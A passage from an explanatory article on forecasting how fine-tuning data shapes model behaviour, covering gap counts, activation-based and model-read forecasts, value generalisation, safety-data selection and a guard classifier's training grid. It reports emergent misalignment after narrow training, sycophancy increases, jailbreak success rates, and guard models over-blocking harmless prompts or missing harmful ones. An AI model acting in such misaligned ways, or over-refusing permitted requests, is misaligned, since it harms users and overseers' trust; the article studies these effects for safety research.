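$p_c$ is the probability that pair $c$ fails after training, $e_c$ is 1 if the pair is empty and 0 otherwise, $b_c$ is its failure rate before training, and $f_c$ is how common it was in pretraining. If gaps cause failures, $\beta_1$ should be positive. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten failures per predictor, or 30 here, but the invented example has only 12. Even with enough failures, the regression can't adjust for unmeasured causes, so removing pairs from the data at random and retraining would give better evidence.

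### Forecasts that use the model

Other methods also try to predict a model's behaviour before fine-tuning, so a fair test should include them. In the method of Wang and colleagues, each layer's activation $a$ on a test question becomes

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha h$$

where $h$ is the base model's average activation over the training data and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to apply it.

The method detected shifts that keyword and semantic checks missed entirely, but it often got their size wrong. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on text that promoted pandas without mentioning them made it name the panda as its favourite animal 63.4% of the time. The method predicted 23.2%, and the two simpler checks predicted 0%.

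The forecast also depends on $\alpha$, which the team chose by trying a range of values and taking the best result. A developer making a real forecast would have no result to compare with. For one set of harmless instructions, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%. The method predicted 46.90% with $\alpha = 1$, 52.10% with $\alpha = 2$ and 1.10% with $\alpha = 3$, where the model was producing nonsense. The paper reports 52.10% as its prediction.

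The method needed just four of the 8,747 Reagan examples to predict a rise, though only from 9.4% to 15.6%. But every example in that dataset carried the bias, and the team expects prediction from mixed data to be harder.

Averaging activations may also discard the information that a gap count uses, which is which attributes occur together. If each attribute contributes separately to the activations, a dataset of half Welsh refusals and half English answers has the same average as one of half English refusals and half Welsh answers, although the two would train opposite behaviors. Real activations also represent some combinations, so the averages would probably differ a little.

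Chen and colleagues have a language model read the data instead. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase a particular failure, such as sycophancy. They score forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a random case in which the failure increased gets a higher forecast than a random case in which it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Frontier models that simply read 100 examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

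A more elaborate system scored 0.801. In it, GPT-5 samples and searches the dataset, reports any corrupting patterns, and then rates how coherently they push towards the failure in question. A logistic regression combines that rating with the dataset's strongest push towards any failure, how often this failure followed fine-tuning in the past, and how often the model already shows it. The score is for models and datasets not used to fit the regression. However, each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and many contained deliberately planted faults. The system also searches for bad examples, so it might not detect that good ones are missing.

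Another approach predicts which test prompts will produce misaligned responses. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data such as insecure code. A model's activations on test prompts before this training explained 22% to 52% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. However, the team needed scores from models that had already been trained on the narrow data to fit the prediction.

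### Predicting how one value affects others

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, predict how training a model to follow one value changes how well it follows others. They reduced 211 principles from Anthropic's constitution to 66 values that a single response can show, such as honesty and consideration towards third parties. They used four models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

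They first taught each model to follow instructions using 19,748 Tülu 3 examples unrelated to the values. They then trained a separate copy on each value, using DPO on 4,000 preference pairs. In a second set of experiments, they used supervised fine-tuning on responses to generated prompts, starting with 5,000 prompts per value. To measure the results, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions.

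If the model supports value $v_2$ in a share $a$ of the relevant scenarios before training on $v_1$, and $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

$$G(v_1,v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the distance to 100%, so $G$ is 0.5. A fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5. For each model and training method, the results form a table of 49 trained values by 66 tested values.

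The team compared five ways to represent a value as a list of numbers, and used the similarity between two values' representations to predict the effect of training on one of them. The simplest represents the text of the value's definition. The second uses a general-purpose text model to represent responses that support the value and responses that oppose it, then takes the difference. The other three use the model's internals: how its weights change after training on such responses, how its activations differ between them, and the direction in which DPO would push those activations.

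Similarity between definitions barely predicted the actual effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Methods using example responses did better, and the best methods based on activations reached 0.45, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects. No similarity measure could score above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty.

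The representations also helped predict how well a model keeps to several values at once. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They inserted a response that violated those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to following them. Models trained on sets with more similar activations were more likely to return, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation was only 0.12 when using representations of the definitions, which could easily be chance.

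Similarities between values were much the same across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84, so a developer might be able to use a small model to make predictions about a larger one. But this method represents the value and not the dataset that teaches it, so two datasets that teach honesty would get the same forecast even if one covered 20 languages and the other only English.

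Liu and colleagues searched six public preference datasets for pairs that separate each value from its opposite. They found too few pairs for 17 of the 66 values and had to drop those values from the preference experiments. By counting pairs, they found a gap in the public data that they could not have found from the representations of the values.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
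| Gap count | Labels for every example | A list of missing combinations |
| Wang and colleagues | The base model's activations on the data and test questions | How often a named behaviour will occur |
| Chen and colleagues | A model to read the data, and results from earlier fine-tuning | The probability that a named failure will increase |
| Liu and colleagues | Activations on responses for and against each value | How training on one value will affect another |

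Developers can't tell from a gap count whether a model will fail or how badly. But they can make one before choosing a base model, and each entry describes an example someone could write. Someone has to choose the attributes to count, and the other methods similarly need someone to name the behaviour or value of interest.

A developer can also combine the methods, so the test should measure how much the count improves a forecast based on the model. The improvement could be small. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) tried to detect false answers to trivia questions from the probabilities a model assigned to its own words. Adding counts of how often the wording appeared in pretraining data raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points, about the same as the variation in the results. The study counted wording rather than attributes,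 but it suggests that a model's own signals may already contain much of the information a count would add.

### Filling a gap as an experiment

A developer who adds examples to an empty cell can also learn whether the gap was causing failures, if there is something to compare the result with. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) made such a comparison by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 instructions that asked for lists or for poems, and adding 50 safety examples in one of several styles. Only safety examples in the same style as the instructions fully preserved the model's safety in both cases. The number of safety examples was always the same, so the benefit came from the combination of style and refusal.

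Examples in the same cell can differ greatly in how useful they are for training, though. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divided harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. A table of prompt type by desired response would put both sets in the same cell. Yet across three models, training on the prompts answered unsafely led to fewer successful attacks than training on those already refused.

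The team then compared the model's activations for each safety example's response with its activations for its own response to the same prompt. They ranked an example higher the more its response moved the activations toward refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on seven ordinary tasks, adding 1% safety examples each time. Attacks succeeded 59.23% of the time on average with randomly chosen safety examples, but 13.70% with the highest-ranked ones.

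*C-Instrument* (Zhang, 2026) applied a similar idea to a grid that crosses harm topics with ways of asking. The model was a 4-billion-parameter guard, which labels prompts safe or unsafe. Each topic has a written policy, and a generator writes pairs of prompts on either side of the policy's boundary. For example, the guard should allow a request to explain what a phishing email looks like and block a request for help writing a convincing one.

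Zhang tests the guard eight times on each of a set of unseen prompts at several points during training, and gives each cell $c$ the score

$$s_c = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_c^k - \bar{r}^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - \bar{r}^k)^2}$$

where $r_c^k$ is the cell's pass rate at point $k$ and $\bar{r}^k$ is the average over all cells. A cell that improves along with the average scores near 1, and one that stays behind gets a large negative score. A cell with a perfect pass rate throughout scores exactly 0, so a developer also needs to look at the pass rate itself.

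One privacy cell, on the difference between public and private information, stayed at 80% while the average rose to 98%. Its score was −11.9, and the next lowest was −0.33. Adding 187 untargeted examples to the wider privacy topic did not change its accuracy of 0.733. Zhang then wrote examples like the prompts the guard got wrong, about personal details of fictional characters and sensitive facts about real acquaintances, and accuracy rose to 0.80.

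The improvement from 0.733 to 0.80 is small and has no error bars. Going from 11 to 12 correct answers out of 15 would produce it. Still, the score is useful because it measures the guard's performance in each cell. A count of training examples would have shown the privacy cell getting fuller, even though the guard learned nothing from the 187 additions. A developer would have had to divide that cell further to find the two kinds of prompt that mattered.

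Training on the whole grid had a downside that was barely visible on the main benchmark, XSTest. The table gives error rates before and after reinforcement learning on the new data.

| Test | Harmless prompts blocked, before | After | Harmful prompts missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 22.4% | 12.8% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 10.8% | 6.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% |
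| WildGuardTest, ordinary | 11.4% | 4.3% | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| ToxicChat, real users | 5.9% | 4.2% | 14.4% | 21.0% |

The guard blocked fewer harmless prompts on every test, but it also missed more harmful ones. On XSTest, it missed one more harmful prompt out of 200. Zhang concludes that training made the guard more permissive overall instead of better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and reports no evidence yet that filling cells reduces missed attacks.

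Filling one cell can also reduce accuracy in others. When Zhang added sexual content as a new topic, the guard learned it, but its balanced accuracy across the grid fell from 0.944 to 0.916, with the largest losses in privacy and discrimination. Zhang's procedure retests every existing topic, so it rejected the addition, which would have looked successful if only the new cell had been tested.
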